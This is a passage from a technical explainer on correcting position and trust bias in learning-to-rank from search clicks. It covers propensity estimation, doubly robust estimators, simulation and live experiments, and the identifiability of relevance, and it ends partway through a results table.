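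A fixed threshold thus adds an error floor for every item whose propensity is below it. Lowering the threshold as data accumulate avoids this. In the five-item simulations, Oosterhuis set the threshold τ to 10/√N, where N is the number of displayed rankings. The threshold was 0.1 at ten thousand rankings and 0.01 at a million, and at a billion it no longer affected any item.

Clipping is standard practice. In his paper on the limits of "unbiased" methods, Oosterhuis lists it as the most important reason they are rarely unbiased in use, ahead of inaccurate propensities and incorrect click models. He finds it surprising that researchers emphasise that their estimators are unbiased and then run their experiments with biased versions. Clipping is easy to defend when data are scarce, because it often reduces variance by much more than it adds bias, but the guarantee of convergence does not hold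 with a fixed threshold.

### Measuring propensities by swapping results

To estimate how often users examine each rank, an operator can show the same results at different ranks. Suppose the engine tosses a coin before each search and exchanges the first two results if it lands tails. A gets clicks in 40% of its showings in first place and 20% of its showings in second place. Its relevance is the same in both, so it cancels:

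(p₂ × R) / (p₁ × R) = 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5

The items and queries can differ from search to search. Because the coin decides the order, the results that stay first and those that move to second have the same average relevance, which cancels in the ratio. Random click noise also cancels if it is equally common at both ranks. Under trust bias, the ratio no longer measures examination alone, because that bias remains in it.

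Joachims and colleagues ran such an experiment for seven days on a search engine for scientific articles. Before displaying each ranking, they swapped the top result with the result at a random rank down to the 21st. After smoothing, the lowest relative propensity was about 0.12. An operator needs to swap results on only a small part of the traffic and can then apply the ratios to all other clicks.

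Wang and colleagues used a less disruptive version on an email search and a file search. They swapped only neighbouring results, then multiplied the examination ratios between adjacent ranks. For example, if users examine the second rank half as often as the first, and the third 0.8 times as often as the second, they examine the third 0.4 times as often as the first. The researchers also fully shuffled the top three email results and the top five file results. The two methods gave similar propensities, which supports the assumption that examination depends on rank alone, at least for these short lists.

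They measured the harm to users by the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1/rank over the results that users clicked. It falls when people have to go further down the list to find what they want.

| Change to the displayed results | Email search | File search |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the top results | −13.9% | −31.0% |
| Exchange ranks 1 and 2 | −6.8% | −12.4% |
| Exchange ranks 2 and 3 | −0.6% | +3.8% |

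The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant, but the difference in the third is not. Exchanges further down made no significant difference either, but users click there less often, so an operator may have to run them for longer. Exchanging the top two results does the most harm, but the operator can't leave it out because every other ratio is relative to the first rank.

### Estimating propensities without deliberate swaps

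Many operators already have records of the same document at different ranks, because they often test a new ranker by sending some users to it at random. The two rankers may place the same document second and fourth. Agarwal and colleagues treat each such case as a swap that has already happened. They divide each click by the number of times the rankers would have placed that document at that rank, because users are seldom split evenly between the rankers. They combine the evidence from all pairs of ranks. The main condition is that the choice of ranker does not depend on the query. A randomised test guarantees this, but rankers deployed one after another may have received different queries.

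They checked the method against deliberate swaps on two systems. On the full-text search engine of arXiv, a repository of scientific papers, they collected about 53,000 queries in the summer of 2018 and used half for swaps and half for the new method. The two sets of propensities mostly agreed, and the new method's were more precise. On Google Drive, the two rankers showed an identical top five for 75% of queries, so those queries contributed nothing. The estimates from the remaining queries still closely resembled those from swaps. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018) extends the approach to examination probabilities that vary with the context of the search.

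A different approach estimates examination and relevance together from ordinary clicks. Wang and colleagues used expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between estimating the hidden events and updating the probabilities. Suppose the current estimates for B are an examination probability of 0.5 and a relevance of 0.6. If a user clicks, B was relevant. If not, the chance that it was relevant but unseen is (0.5 × 0.6)/0.7 = 0.43. Averaging over all showings gives an updated relevance of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.43 = 0.6, so the estimates have stopped changing. They would also stop changing at an examination probability of 1 and a relevance of 0.3, which fit the clicks on B equally well. Choosing between such answers requires data on the same item at several ranks. Private emails seldom provide this, so Wang and colleagues predicted relevance from the features of each item and relied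 on similar items appearing at different ranks.

On email search, a ranker trained with these propensities scored 1.95% higher than one trained without correction, close to the 2.14% gained with propensities from swaps. On file search, neither correction made much difference. The scoring also used propensities from swaps, which may have favoured the ranker trained on them.

Later comparisons were less favourable to the algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues, two of whom had helped to develop it, found that its estimates for Google Drive differed substantially from those obtained by swaps. They argue that an accurate model of relevance is as hard to build as the ranker, and that an inaccurate one biases the propensities. In *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search*, Aslanyan and Porwal (2018) trained a ranker for eBay with propensities from their own method. It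 outperformed both an uncorrected ranker and one corrected by expectation-maximisation. If an operator has randomised tests of several rankers, the swaps in those tests are the safer source of propensities.

Some recent work looks for alternatives to correcting clicks with a single number per rank. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) argues that most methods combine all effects of user behaviour into one propensity, which makes it hard to correct for position and trust together. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) reviews econometric methods that don't use explicit propensities.

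Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, add the missing measure of confidence in the estimates. Their neural network predicts a probability distribution for each relevance, and they fit another for the examination probability of each rank, so an operator can use a wide distribution as a sign that the data leave the value open. The width is only an approximate guide, because they show that their training objective would, in theory, let each distribution shrink to a single point even when other values remain possible. They defend the approach as a useful heuristic.

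### Doubly robust estimation

Weighting uses nothing but clicks, so an item without clicks gets an estimate of zero even if the engine hardly ever displayed it. A doubly robust estimator starts from a model's prediction of relevance, R̂, and uses weighted clicks to correct it. Without trust bias, the version by Oosterhuis is

R̂ + average of (c − pₖR̂) / ρ

Here pₖ is the probability that a user examines the rank at which the item appeared in a given search, or zero if the engine did not display the item. The propensity ρ is the average of pₖ over all searches. The model predicts a click with probability pₖR̂, so the correction depends on how far the actual clicks differ from that prediction.

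Suppose an item has relevance 0.5, and the engine shows it in first place, where users always examine it, in one search in ten and hides it in the rest. Plain weighting counts each search where the item is hidden as having no click, and its estimate has variance 4.75/n over n searches. If the model's prediction is exactly right, the doubly robust estimate adjusts that prediction only when the engine shows the item, and its variance is 2.5/n.

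The prediction also offsets the bias from clipping. In the earlier example, with relevance 0.5, an examination probability of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.2, clipping alone gave an estimate of 0.25. With a prediction of 0.4, the doubly robust estimate tends to 0.4 + (0.05 − 0.04)/0.2 = 0.45. The remaining bias is the product of the clipping error and the prediction error, so it is zero if either error is zero.

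In Oosterhuis's simulations with five items displayed per ranking, the doubly robust method performed better after a million rankings than plain weighting did after a billion. On the Yahoo data, the doubly robust method scored 1.602 after a million rankings and 1.623 after a billion, close to the best possible 1.628. When every ranking displayed all the items, plain weighting caught up after about ten million rankings. With ten thousand rankings or fewer, the doubly robust method performed poorly in some settings.

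A doubly robust estimate gives less protection here than in other fields, where it is right if either the propensities or the predictions are right. The engine can't observe which results users examine, so Oosterhuis had to build the probability that users examine each rank into the correction itself, and his proof requires those probabilities to be correct. If the engine always displays an item at the same rank and nothing is clipped, pₖ equals ρ, the prediction cancels, and only plain weighting remains, as happens with A and B in the original example.

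*Document Similarity Enhanced IPS Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) uses the similarity between documents at low and high ranks as another source of information. It reports improvements over existing weighting methods mainly when the engine displays 30 or more results.

### When the propensity is wrong

If users examine a rank with probability p but the operator assumes p̂, the weighted estimate tends to R × p/p̂. The error floor is the difference between that value and R. The table shows the effect when users examine the second position half the time and the operator assumes a different probability. The last column gives the relevances at which an item in second place is ranked incorrectly relative to A.

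| Assumed examination probability | B's estimate tends to | Error floor for B | Relevances that end up in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (no correction) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 to 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.375 | 0.225 | 0.40 to 0.64 |
| 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.40 to 0.56 |
| 0.50 (correct) | 0.60 | 0 | none |
| 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.32 to 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 to 0.40 |

With an assumed probability of 0.7, B's estimate is still too low, but it is above A's 0.40, so the order is right. With 0.8, B's estimate is 0.375, and A stays on top permanently. The two estimates are equal at 0.75.

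Assuming too low a probability causes the opposite mistake. At 0.25, an item of relevance 0.3 gets an estimate of 0.15/0.25 = 0.6 and overtakes A, which is more relevant. B's error floor at 0.25 is twice as large as with no correction. Overestimating the probability can never raise the floor above its uncorrected level, because the estimate stays between the uncorrected value and the true one. Overestimating was also the safer mistake in simulations by Joachims and colleagues.

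Some of this error comes from the swap experiment. If the engine shows A 100 times in each position, the measured ratio has a standard error of about 0.12, so a reading of 0.4 or 0.6 would not be unusual. With 10,000 showings in each position, the standard error is about 0.012. If an operator stops after 100 and applies the measured ratio to every later click, the error in that ratio remains.

*Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) similarly shows that the gap between true and estimated propensities determines the bias in recommender systems. Its remedy blends each item's propensity with an estimate for the whole collection, which pulls extreme values towards the middle. The proof that this reduces the bias assumes that the operator can choose the strength of the blending on an unbiased validation set. Ordinary clicks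 do not provide one, so the operator may still have to show some users shuffled results.

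## The experiment in which more clicks did not help

Joachims and colleagues proved that weighted clicks average out to the truth, and in the same paper they tested what happens without the weights. They trained a ranker on more and more raw clicks and found that it hardly improved. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2016 and won the best-paper award at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining. Many later researchers have copied its set-up.

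### Simulating the clicks

A real click log does not record which results were relevant, so you can't use it to measure how far a ranker falls short of the best one. The researchers therefore started with data from the Yahoo Learning to Rank Challenge, in which human judges had rated documents from 0 to 4 for a large number of queries. The team counted documents rated 3 or 4 as relevant and the rest as irrelevant.

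They trained a production ranker, the system whose results the simulated users would see, on 1% of the judgments. To produce clicks, a program drew a query at random and sorted its documents with this ranker. The simulated user examined the result at rank k with probability 1/k. Of the results they examined, they clicked every relevant one and 10% of the irrelevant ones. About 33% of all clicks fell on irrelevant results.

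The team scored each finished ranker on queries not used in training, using the judges' ratings instead of clicks. The score was the sum of the ranks of the relevant documents, so lower was better. *Accelerated Convergence for Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2020), which reuses the set-up with a million clicks, gives two reasons for simulating. Researchers can choose how severe the position bias is, and they can measure performance directly instead of relying on possibly unreliable estimates.

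### Two learners and two reference lines

Both learners were ranking support vector machines, which score a document by a weighted sum of features describing how well it matches the query. In training, the learner compares each clicked document with every other document for the same query. The loss for each pair is zero if the clicked document scores at least one point higher, and otherwise grows with the shortfall.

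Suppose the clicked document scores 2.0 and the other three score 0.5, 1.8 and 2.5. The losses for those three are 0, 0.8 and 1.5, totaling 2.3, though only one of them ranks above the clicked document. The total loss is never smaller than the number of documents ranked above the clicked one, so reducing the loss tends to move clicked documents up the list.

The naive learner adds up these losses over all clicks. The weighted learner first divides each loss by the chance that the user examined the clicked result. If the click in the example came from rank 10, its loss counts as 23 instead of 2.3. Each learner's penalty on large feature weights was tuned on a separate set of validation clicks, using the same correction for the weighted learner and none for the naive one. The learners were otherwise identical.

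The researchers compared both learners with the production ranker, which is what an operator already has, and with a ranker of the same type trained on all the judgments in the training set. The second comparison shows how well this type of ranker can perform when the relevant documents are known.

### The learning curves

Joachims and colleagues published the results as a chart without a table of values, so the evidence is the shape of the curves. As the number of clicks grew, the weighted learner approached the performance of the ranker trained on full judgments. The naive learner's curve was "essentially flat" and did not reach that level. The researchers attributed this to bias, which dominated the naive learner's error and did not shrink with more data.

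A flat curve can also mean that a model is too simple for its task. The ranker trained on full judgments used the same linear scoring and performed better, which largely rules that out here. The weighted learner also ranked better using the same clicks, so the log contained the information needed for a better ranking.

With few clicks, however, the naive learner did better than the weighted learner, because weighting increases the variance. Clipping improved the weighted learner's results on small training sets. The strongest clipping is equivalent to using raw clicks, so with an ideal threshold the weighted learner would never do worse than the naive one. But the team had to choose the threshold using validation clicks, and they had too few to find the best value every time. They expected this problem to be rare in practice because operators usually have plenty of clicks.

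### Stronger bias, more noise and wrong propensities

To vary the strength of the position bias, the researchers changed the probability that a user examines the result at rank k from 1/k to (1/k)^η. Users examine the tenth result 32% of the time when η is 0.5 and 1% of the time when η is 2. The researchers removed the mistaken clicks and trained both learners on 45,000 clicks and then on 225,000. Weighting helped whenever the bias was substantial. Five times as much data improved the weighted learner further but had no effect on the naive one.

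Next they restored the original position bias and raised the share of examined irrelevant results that users clicked from 0 to 30%. At 30%, 59.8% of all clicks were on irrelevant results. The weighted learner's lead grew with the noise, and the weighted learner again improved when the team raised the number of clicks from 170,000 to 850,000. This agrees with the earlier two-item calculation, in which random mistakes harmed the naive learner more because they accumulate at the top of the page.

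In the third test, the weighted learner received 170,000 clicks but used the wrong propensities. The true exponent was 1, and its weights were based on other exponents. An assumed exponent of 0.5 overestimates how often users look far down the list, so a click at rank 10 counts as about three clicks instead of ten. Overestimates were tolerable, and the weighted learner could still do substantially better than the naive one. An assumed exponent of 2 underestimates how often users look that far, so the same click would count as a hundred. Underestimates could do harm.

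The weakness of all these tests is that the simulated users behaved exactly as the correction assumes. Whether they examined a result depended only on its rank, and they made mistakes equally often at every rank. None of them trusted the top result more than the others or stopped reading after finding a good answer. Even the test with wrong propensities changed only the exponent and kept the rest of the model. Under these conditions, the theory already predicts that the weighted learner will find the best available ranker with enough clicks. Beyond this, the simulations show that the naive learner's floor is high enough to matter on realistic documents and appears at quantities of data an operator might have.

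### The live test

The researchers then tried both learners on real users of arXiv's full-text search engine. The engine scored documents on 1,000 features, using weights its builders had set by hand. The researchers took clicks from 21 days of the engine's log, using 5,437 from the first 16 days for training and 1,755 from the last five for validation. After choosing the learners' settings, they retrained both on all 21 days.

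The propensities came from the swap experiment described earlier, which covered the first 21 ranks. For every lower rank the team reused the value for the 21st, so no click counted more than about eight times as much as a click on the first result.

The experiment compared the rankers by interleaving, which merges two rankings into one list and tracks which ranker's results users click. Suppose the weighted ranker lists pages X, Y, Z and the naive ranker lists Y, W, X. A coin toss decides which ranker goes first, and they then take turns adding their next result. If that page is already in the list, the ranker adds nothing that turn. If the weighted ranker starts, the user sees X, Y, W, Z. If the naive ranker starts, the user sees Y, X, W, Z.

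If a user clicks only X, the weighted ranker wins the query because it ranked X higher. If the user clicks only Y, the naive ranker wins, and clicks on both produce a tie. Because of the coin toss, neither ranker gets the top position more often, so position bias does not systematically favour either one. The advantage of interleaving over A/B testing, which shows each ranking to a different group of users, is that the same person judges both rankings on the same query.

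Balanced interleaving, the version used here, can favor one list even when the user clicks at random. If two lists differ only in that one moves the top result to the bottom, every other result stands one place higher in that list, and random clicks will usually make it win. *Taking the Counterfactual Online* (2020) compares a newer method with three other variants: team-draft, probabilistic and optimized interleaving.

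| Weighted ranker against | Queries won | Queries lost | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production ranker | 87 | 48 | 83 |
| Naive ranker | 95 | 60 | 102 |

Excluding ties, the weighted ranker won 64% of queries against the production ranker and 61% against the naive one. If the rankers were equally good, differences this large would be unlikely (p = 0.001 and p = 0.006). These p-values assume that queries are independent, although one person may have made several.

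The live test used clicks from real users instead of a click model, so it supports the correction in a way that the simulations cannot. It also shows that ignoring the bias did harm on a real search engine. But it does not show whether the naive ranker had stopped improving, because the team trained each ranker on only one quantity of data, about 7,200 clicks. When Joachims and colleagues summarised the work in 2018, they still based their expectation that more clicks would increase the weighted ranker's advantage on the simulations.

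### Neural rankers and a billion rankings

The original experiment used only linear rankers, but most modern rankers are nonlinear. Oosterhuis ran the most extensive test of the learning curves with neural networks, in the simulations he used to evaluate his doubly robust method. He used search data from Yahoo, Microsoft and Istella, and increased the number of displayed rankings from ten thousand to a billion. As in the original experiment, he trained the production ranker on 1% of the judgments.

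His simulated users also had trust bias. In the version where each ranking displayed every document, they clicked 67% of the irrelevant results they examined at the first rank and a smaller share at lower ranks. The weighted learner corrected for both biases using the true constants of the click model. The table gives the expected number of clicks on relevant items, averaged over twenty runs, so higher is better.

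| Data | Production ranker | Learner | 10,000 rankings | 1 million | 1 billion | Full judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 1.641 | Naive | 1.642 | 1.642 | 1.645 | 1.764 |
| Yahoo | 1.641 | Weighted | 1.643 | 1.716 | 1.762 | 1.764 |
| Microsoft | 1.372 | Naive | 1.369 | 1.374 | 1.374 | 1.531 |
| Microsoft | 1.372 | Weighted | 1.368 | 1.468 | 1.532 | 1.531 |
| Istella | 1.769 | Naive | 1.757 | 1.777 | 1.777 | 2.025 |
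| Istella | 1.769 | Weighted | 1.766 | 1.953 | 2.033 | 2.025 |

On the Yahoo data, the naive learner closed only about 3% of the gap between the production ranker and the ranker trained on full judgments, even after a billion rankings. The weighted learner closed about 98%. The naive learner also barely improved with more clicks when each ranking displayed only five results. On the Yahoo data, its score rose from 1.495 to 1.500, while full judgments gave 1.628. The plateau is therefore not limited to linear rankers.

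How much the naive learner improves depends on the simulated users. Oosterhuis notes that trust bias seemed to have a particularly large effect when rankings displayed every document, and there the naive learner barely improved on the production ranker. The users again followed the model that the correction assumes. In a separate test with five displayed results, he gave the learners constants that treated all five positions alike, and both the weighted learner and the doubly robust method performed dramatically worse.

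*A General Framework for Counterfactual Learning-to-Rank* (2018) also extended the original set-up to a neural network, but it gives learning curves only for weighted learners. These learners improved with more clicks, and the network overtook a linear ranker once it had enough. The paper compares them with naive learners at only one click count, about 174,000 on the Yahoo data. The scores use the logarithmic rank weights introduced earlier, so higher is better.

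| Ranker | Weighted clicks? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, as in the 2016 paper | No | 0.622 |
| Linear, as in the 2016 paper | Yes | 0.641 |
| LambdaRank, based on decision trees | No | 0.644 |
| Two-layer neural network | Yes | 0.652 |

LambdaRank slightly outperformed the weighted linear ranker, even though it treated every click as a sign of relevance and every missing click as a sign of irrelevance. It had an advantage because it was trained for a measure close to the one used for scoring, while the linear ranker was trained for the sum of ranks. The result still shows that using a more flexible model can sometimes help as much as correcting for bias, but it doesn't show that LambdaRank would have kept improving with more clicks.

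### Better production rankers and less obedient users

The production ranker in the original experiment was trained on only 1% of the judgments, so it ranked poorly, and it always displayed the same order for a given query. Niu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Robustness of Counterfactual Learning to Rank Models*, argue that this casts doubt on how well the corrections would work on a good search engine. They trained neural rankers on 20 simulated searches for each training query and varied the production ranker and the users. They did not vary the number of clicks, so their results concern the size of the harm and not the plateau.

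The experiment began under the usual conditions, with a production ranker trained on 1% of the Yahoo judgments and users who follow the position-based model. The score is based on the first five results, and the best possible score is 1.

| Ranker | Score |
|---|---|
| Production ranker | 0.618 |
| Weighted, propensities estimated from ordinary clicks | 0.638 |
| Best naive ranker | 0.660 |
| Weighted, propensities from a randomised experiment | 0.699 |
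| Full judgments | 0.715 |

Weighting gave a large improvement when the propensities came from a randomised experiment and were very close to the true ones, but it did worse than no correction when they were estimated by expectation-maximisation. On a Microsoft dataset, however, weighting with estimated propensities still beat the best naive ranker, 0.380 to 0.357.

Niu and colleagues also made raw clicks more informative than in the 2016 experiment. Their simulated users were more likely to click a document the higher its rating, whereas the 2016 users treated ratings of 0, 1 and 2 alike. Niu and colleagues suggest this partly explains why their naive rankers did so well.

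The researchers then trained the production ranker on 20% of the judgments. The corrected rankers still usually outperformed it, but they often failed to beat the best naive ranker, probably because a good production ranker already puts relevant documents near the top. The extra clicks that top positions attract then go mostly to relevant documents. The corrections also relied on propensities estimated from the click log, so accurate propensities might still have helped.

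Randomising the displayed order helped the naive rankers too. When the order was completely random, every document had the same chance of appearing at each rank, and the naive rankers performed best of all. Correction therefore helps most when the production ranker is poor and seldom changes its order. The original experiment met both conditions, and they remain common in this research. For example, *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* still trains its production ranker on 1% of the judgments.

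Niu and colleagues also replaced the position-based users with two other kinds but kept the original weak production ranker. Users of one kind read down the page and became less likely to continue after each click. For these users, the ranker weighted using the position-based model, with propensities estimated from the log, scored 0.615. That was slightly below the production ranker and below the best naive ranker, which scored 0.667. A ranker whose weights accounted for the effect of earlier clicks scored 0.695.

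The other kind of user compared neighbouring results before choosing one, and none of the corrections in the study assumed this behaviour. Most of the corrected rankers still scored higher than the naive ones, though some of the differences were not significant. Niu and colleagues suggest that these users' clicks contained a strong position bias, and that even an inaccurate correction removed part of it.

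## What no amount of click data can reveal

In the simulations where weighting nearly matched full judgments, the learner was given the rate at which users examined each rank. A real operator has to estimate these rates, and the click log may not contain enough information to do so.

Suppose an engine has only ever shown an item at rank 3, and its click-through rate has settled at 0.2. Under the position-based model, users might examine the third rank half the time and want the item 40% of the time, since 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Or they might examine that rank 40% of the time and want the item half the time. A billion more showings at rank 3 would confirm the rate but would not show which explanation is right. If users want a competing item 45% of the time, the original item belongs below it under the first explanation and above it under the second.

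The naive estimate is inconsistent, but an operator who knows the examination probabilities can use a better method to recover relevance from the same clicks. In this case, however, relevance is not identifiable. Under the standard definition, which Hager and colleagues use, a model is identifiable if no two different sets of parameter values produce the same distribution of observable data. If two sets do, no method can choose between them from the data alone. If a program's estimate is 0.4 rather than 0.5, that difference comes from its starting values or from an assumption. The operator needs different data or a justified assumption, as do researchers who infer human preferences from behaviour.

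### Which corrections can work at all

Oosterhuis asked what kinds of click behaviour the usual corrections can handle. He first defined a broad class of estimators. Each showing of an item has a display context x, which covers everything about the display that could affect clicks, such as the rank and the surrounding items, but says nothing about the relevance of the item itself. The estimator converts each click or missing click into a number f(c, x), where c is 1 for a click and 0 for none, and averages these numbers over all N showings:

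R̂ = (1/N) Σ f(cᵢ, xᵢ)

Nearly all existing corrections that work directly on clicks fit this form, with different choices of f.

| Estimator | Value of a click | Value of a missing click |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | 1 | 0 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 1/p | 0 |
| Correction for position and trust bias | (1 − β)/α | −β/α |

An estimator in this class is consistent exactly when it is unbiased. The showings are independent draws from the same process, so the expected value of the average is the expected value of a single f(c, x). By the law of large numbers, the average converges to that value as showings accumulate. If that value is R, the estimator is both unbiased and consistent, and otherwise it is neither. Methods that change with the amount of data, such as clipping with a shrinking threshold, are outside this class. To be consistent, they need to be unbiased only in the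 limit, but Oosterhuis argues that his main conclusion still applies to them.

That conclusion concerns the relation between relevance and clicks. Let P be the probability that users click the item in context x. The expected value of f is then

P × f(1, x) + (1 − P) × f(0, x) = f(0, x) + P × [f(1, x) − f(0, x)]

If the engine always displays the item in this context, an unbiased estimator must make the right-hand side equal to R. Solving for P gives

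P = αR + β, where α = 1/[f(1, x) − f(0, x)] and β = −f(0, x)/[f(1, x) − f(0, x)]

The values of f cannot depend on R, because R is what the operator is trying to find. So α and β are fixed numbers for each context, and click probability must be an affine (straight-line) function of relevance. If the relationship is curved, no estimator in the class is unbiased or consistent.

When the engine varies the display, the condition has to hold only on average over the contexts. Suppose users click an item with probability R² in one page layout and 2R − R² in another, and the engine uses each layout half the time. Neither formula is a straight line, but their average is R, so even the plain click-through rate is unbiased. With any other mix, the average is not a straight line. Oosterhuis therefore concludes that an operator who doesn't control the logging policy can have a guarantee only if the relation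 is a straight line in every context.

A method can also be unbiased only because its assumptions rule out position bias. Unbiased LambdaMART, a ranking method from 2019, assumes that at each rank, the probability of a click is a constant t⁺ times the item's relevance R, and the probability of no click is a constant t⁻ times 1 − R. These two probabilities must add up to one for every item. For relevances of 0.4 and 0.8, this requires 0.4t⁺ + 0.6t⁻ = 1 and 0.8t⁺ + 0.2t⁻ = 1, and the only solution is t⁺ = t⁻ = 1. Click probability then equals relevance at every rank, so there is no position bias to correct. The method has reportedly improved real systems, but its stated assumptions cannot explain why.

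### Users who read down the page and users who compare

Oosterhuis gives one example of user behaviour that an estimator in his class can correct for and one that it cannot. In the cascade model, a user reads from the top and stops at the first click. An item's click probability is the chance that the user clicked nothing above it, multiplied by its relevance. If that chance is 0.7, an item of relevance 0.5 gets clicks in 35% of showings, and dividing by 0.7 recovers the 0.5. That chance depends on the other items but not on this one, so the item's click probability is a straight-line function of its relevance.

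Under this model, the operator can read the 0.7 from the log, because users see an item exactly when they have clicked nothing above it. The relevance is therefore identifiable even if the engine never changes its order. This depends on the assumption that people keep reading until they click, but real users often give up.

The other example is the Plackett–Luce choice model from economics. The user looks at every item on the page and picks one, with probability equal to its relevance divided by the total relevance of the page. Suppose the other items have a total relevance of 0.5.

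| Relevance of the item | Click probability |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 |

The click probability rises by the same amount, one sixth, when relevance goes from 0.25 to 0.50 as when it goes from 0.50 to 1.00. To turn clicks back into relevance, a correction would have to multiply the change in clicks by 1.5 in the lower range and by 3 in the upper range. An estimator in Oosterhuis's class has only one multiplier for each context, so it cannot apply both.

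The estimators in the class fail here partly because of how they use the data. A different method could still recover the correct order. On any page, the ratio between two items' click probabilities equals the ratio between their relevances, so comparing clicks within the page shows which item users prefer. But the data also lack the information any method would need to recover the actual level of relevance, because halving every relevance leaves all the click probabilities unchanged.

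### Correcting for trust bias

The click model with trust bias, αₖR + βₖ, is linear in relevance R at every rank, which is why the correction given earlier works. The slope αₖ is how much the click probability rises as relevance goes from 0 to 1, and the offset βₖ is the click probability of an item of relevance 0. Suppose the first rank has a slope of 0.7 and an offset of 0.2, the second has a slope of 0.5 and an offset of 0.05, and the engine always shows an item of relevance 0.4 first and an item of relevance 0.5 second. Their click probabilities are 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.48 and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.30.

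An operator who divides the click rates by the slopes alone gets 0.69 and 0.60, which puts the two items in the wrong order. Subtracting the offsets first gives the true relevances, 0.28/0.7 = 0.40 and 0.25/0.5 = 0.50. The operator could also divide by the examination probabilities, which equal the slope plus the offset (0.90 and 0.55) if users click every relevant item they examine. The table shows the results for these two items and for a less relevant pair.

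| Rank | Relevance | Click probability | Divided by slope | Divided by examination probability | Offset subtracted, then divided by slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Dividing by the examination probabilities happens to get the first pair right, but it gets the second pair wrong. No other choice of weights would do better in general, because the right weights depend on the relevance the operator is trying to estimate. For two items that nobody wants, the click probabilities are 0.20 at the first rank and 0.05 at the second, so a click at the second rank should count four times as much as one at the first. For two items that everybody wants, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.55, so a click at the second rank should count only 1.6 times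 as much.

*When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* proves that if trust differs between ranks and the operator knows nothing about the relevances, no set of weights can guarantee the correct preference between every pair of rankers. This result applies to an earlier method for correcting trust bias, which gives less weight to clicks at ranks where users often click irrelevant items. That method improved search through emails and other personal documents, so a biased correction can still be useful.

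Unlike weighting, the full correction also uses missing clicks. At the first rank in the example, a click counts as 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 and a missing click counts as −0.2/0.7 = −0.29. An item's estimate falls a little each time users ignore it in a place where they would click many things anyway. Errors in the constants carry over into the estimates, and more clicks would not correct them. If the operator assumes an offset of 0.1 at the first rank instead of 0.2, the estimate for the first item becomes 0.54, which again puts it above the item of relevance 0.5.

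### When several answers fit the clicks

So far, we have assumed that the operator knows the constants in advance. The alternative is to estimate relevance and examination together by fitting a click model to the log, as expectation-maximisation does. Oosterhuis found no limit on the kinds of click behaviour a fitted model could handle, but also no general guarantee that it would find the true relevances.

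If the model describes users correctly, the true values give the best possible fit with unlimited data. But other values may fit equally well, and Oosterhuis proved that the method is consistent only if none do. Whether any do depends on both the model and the logged rankings. He knew of no general way to check this, and expected a check to be even less feasible for large neural click models.

He illustrates the problem with four items in two rankings, with the exact click probabilities known.

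| Rank | Item in first ranking | Click probability | Item in second ranking | Click probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | 0.90 | F | 0.80 |
| 2 | F | 0.64 | E | 0.72 |
| 3 | G | 0.40 | H | 0.20 |
| 4 | H | 0.05 | G | 0.10 |

We assume that users always examine the first rank, so E's relevance is 0.9 and F's is 0.8. Both items get 80% as many clicks at the second rank as at the first, so users examine the second rank 80% of the time. G gets four times as many clicks at the third rank as at the fourth, so users examine the third rank four times as often. At both ranks, G gets twice as many clicks as H, so G is twice as relevant.

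The data determine nothing more about G and H. G's relevance could be 0.5, with users examining the third rank 80% of the time, which would place G below E and F. It could also be 1.0, with users examining that rank 40% of the time, which would place G at the top. Any relevance from 0.4 to 1 fits the data perfectly, while a lower value would require an examination probability above one. One more ranking with G or H in either of the first two places would settle the question.

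### The graph condition

*Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) turns this example into a general test. Each rank is a point, and a line connects two ranks if at least one item has appeared at both for the same query. The relevances are identifiable, up to a common scaling factor that does not affect the order of the items, if and only if every rank can be reached from every other along these lines. In the four-item example, one line connects ranks 1 and 2 and another connects ranks 3 and 4, but no line connects the two pairs, so the relevances are not identifiable.

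The proof has two short parts. Let r and o be the true relevances and examination probabilities, and let r′ and o′ be another set that predicts the same clicks, so that r × o = r′ × o′ for every item at every rank where it has appeared. If an item has appeared at both rank 1 and rank 2, then

o′(1)/o(1) = r/r′ = o′(2)/o(2)

The ratio o′/o is therefore the same at both ranks. Following the lines from one rank to the next shows that it is the same at every rank. So r/r′ is the same for all items, which means the alternative relevances differ from the true ones only by a common factor.

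Suppose the ranks fall into two groups with no line between them, because no item has appeared in both. Multiplying the relevance of every item in one group by 1.2 and dividing that group's examination probabilities by 1.2 would leave every click probability unchanged. (As with G, probabilities cannot exceed one, which limits the possible factors but seldom leaves only one.) The order within each group stays the same, but the order between items in different groups remains undetermined.

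Trust bias makes the requirement stricter because each rank then has two unknown constants, a slope and an offset. A single shared item gives only one equation linking two ranks, which isn't enough to determine both constants, but two shared items of different relevance are enough.

Chen and colleagues tested the condition with simulated users who followed the position-based model. The learner reached a perfect ranking when all the ranks were connected, but otherwise its rankings were poor and unstable however many clicks it received. The next table shows the results for ranks in two separate groups, averaged over ten runs. The correlation compares estimated and true relevance, and the ranking score covers the first five results. Both have a maximum of 1.

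| Method | Correlation | Ranking score | Correlation after one swap | Ranking score after one swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
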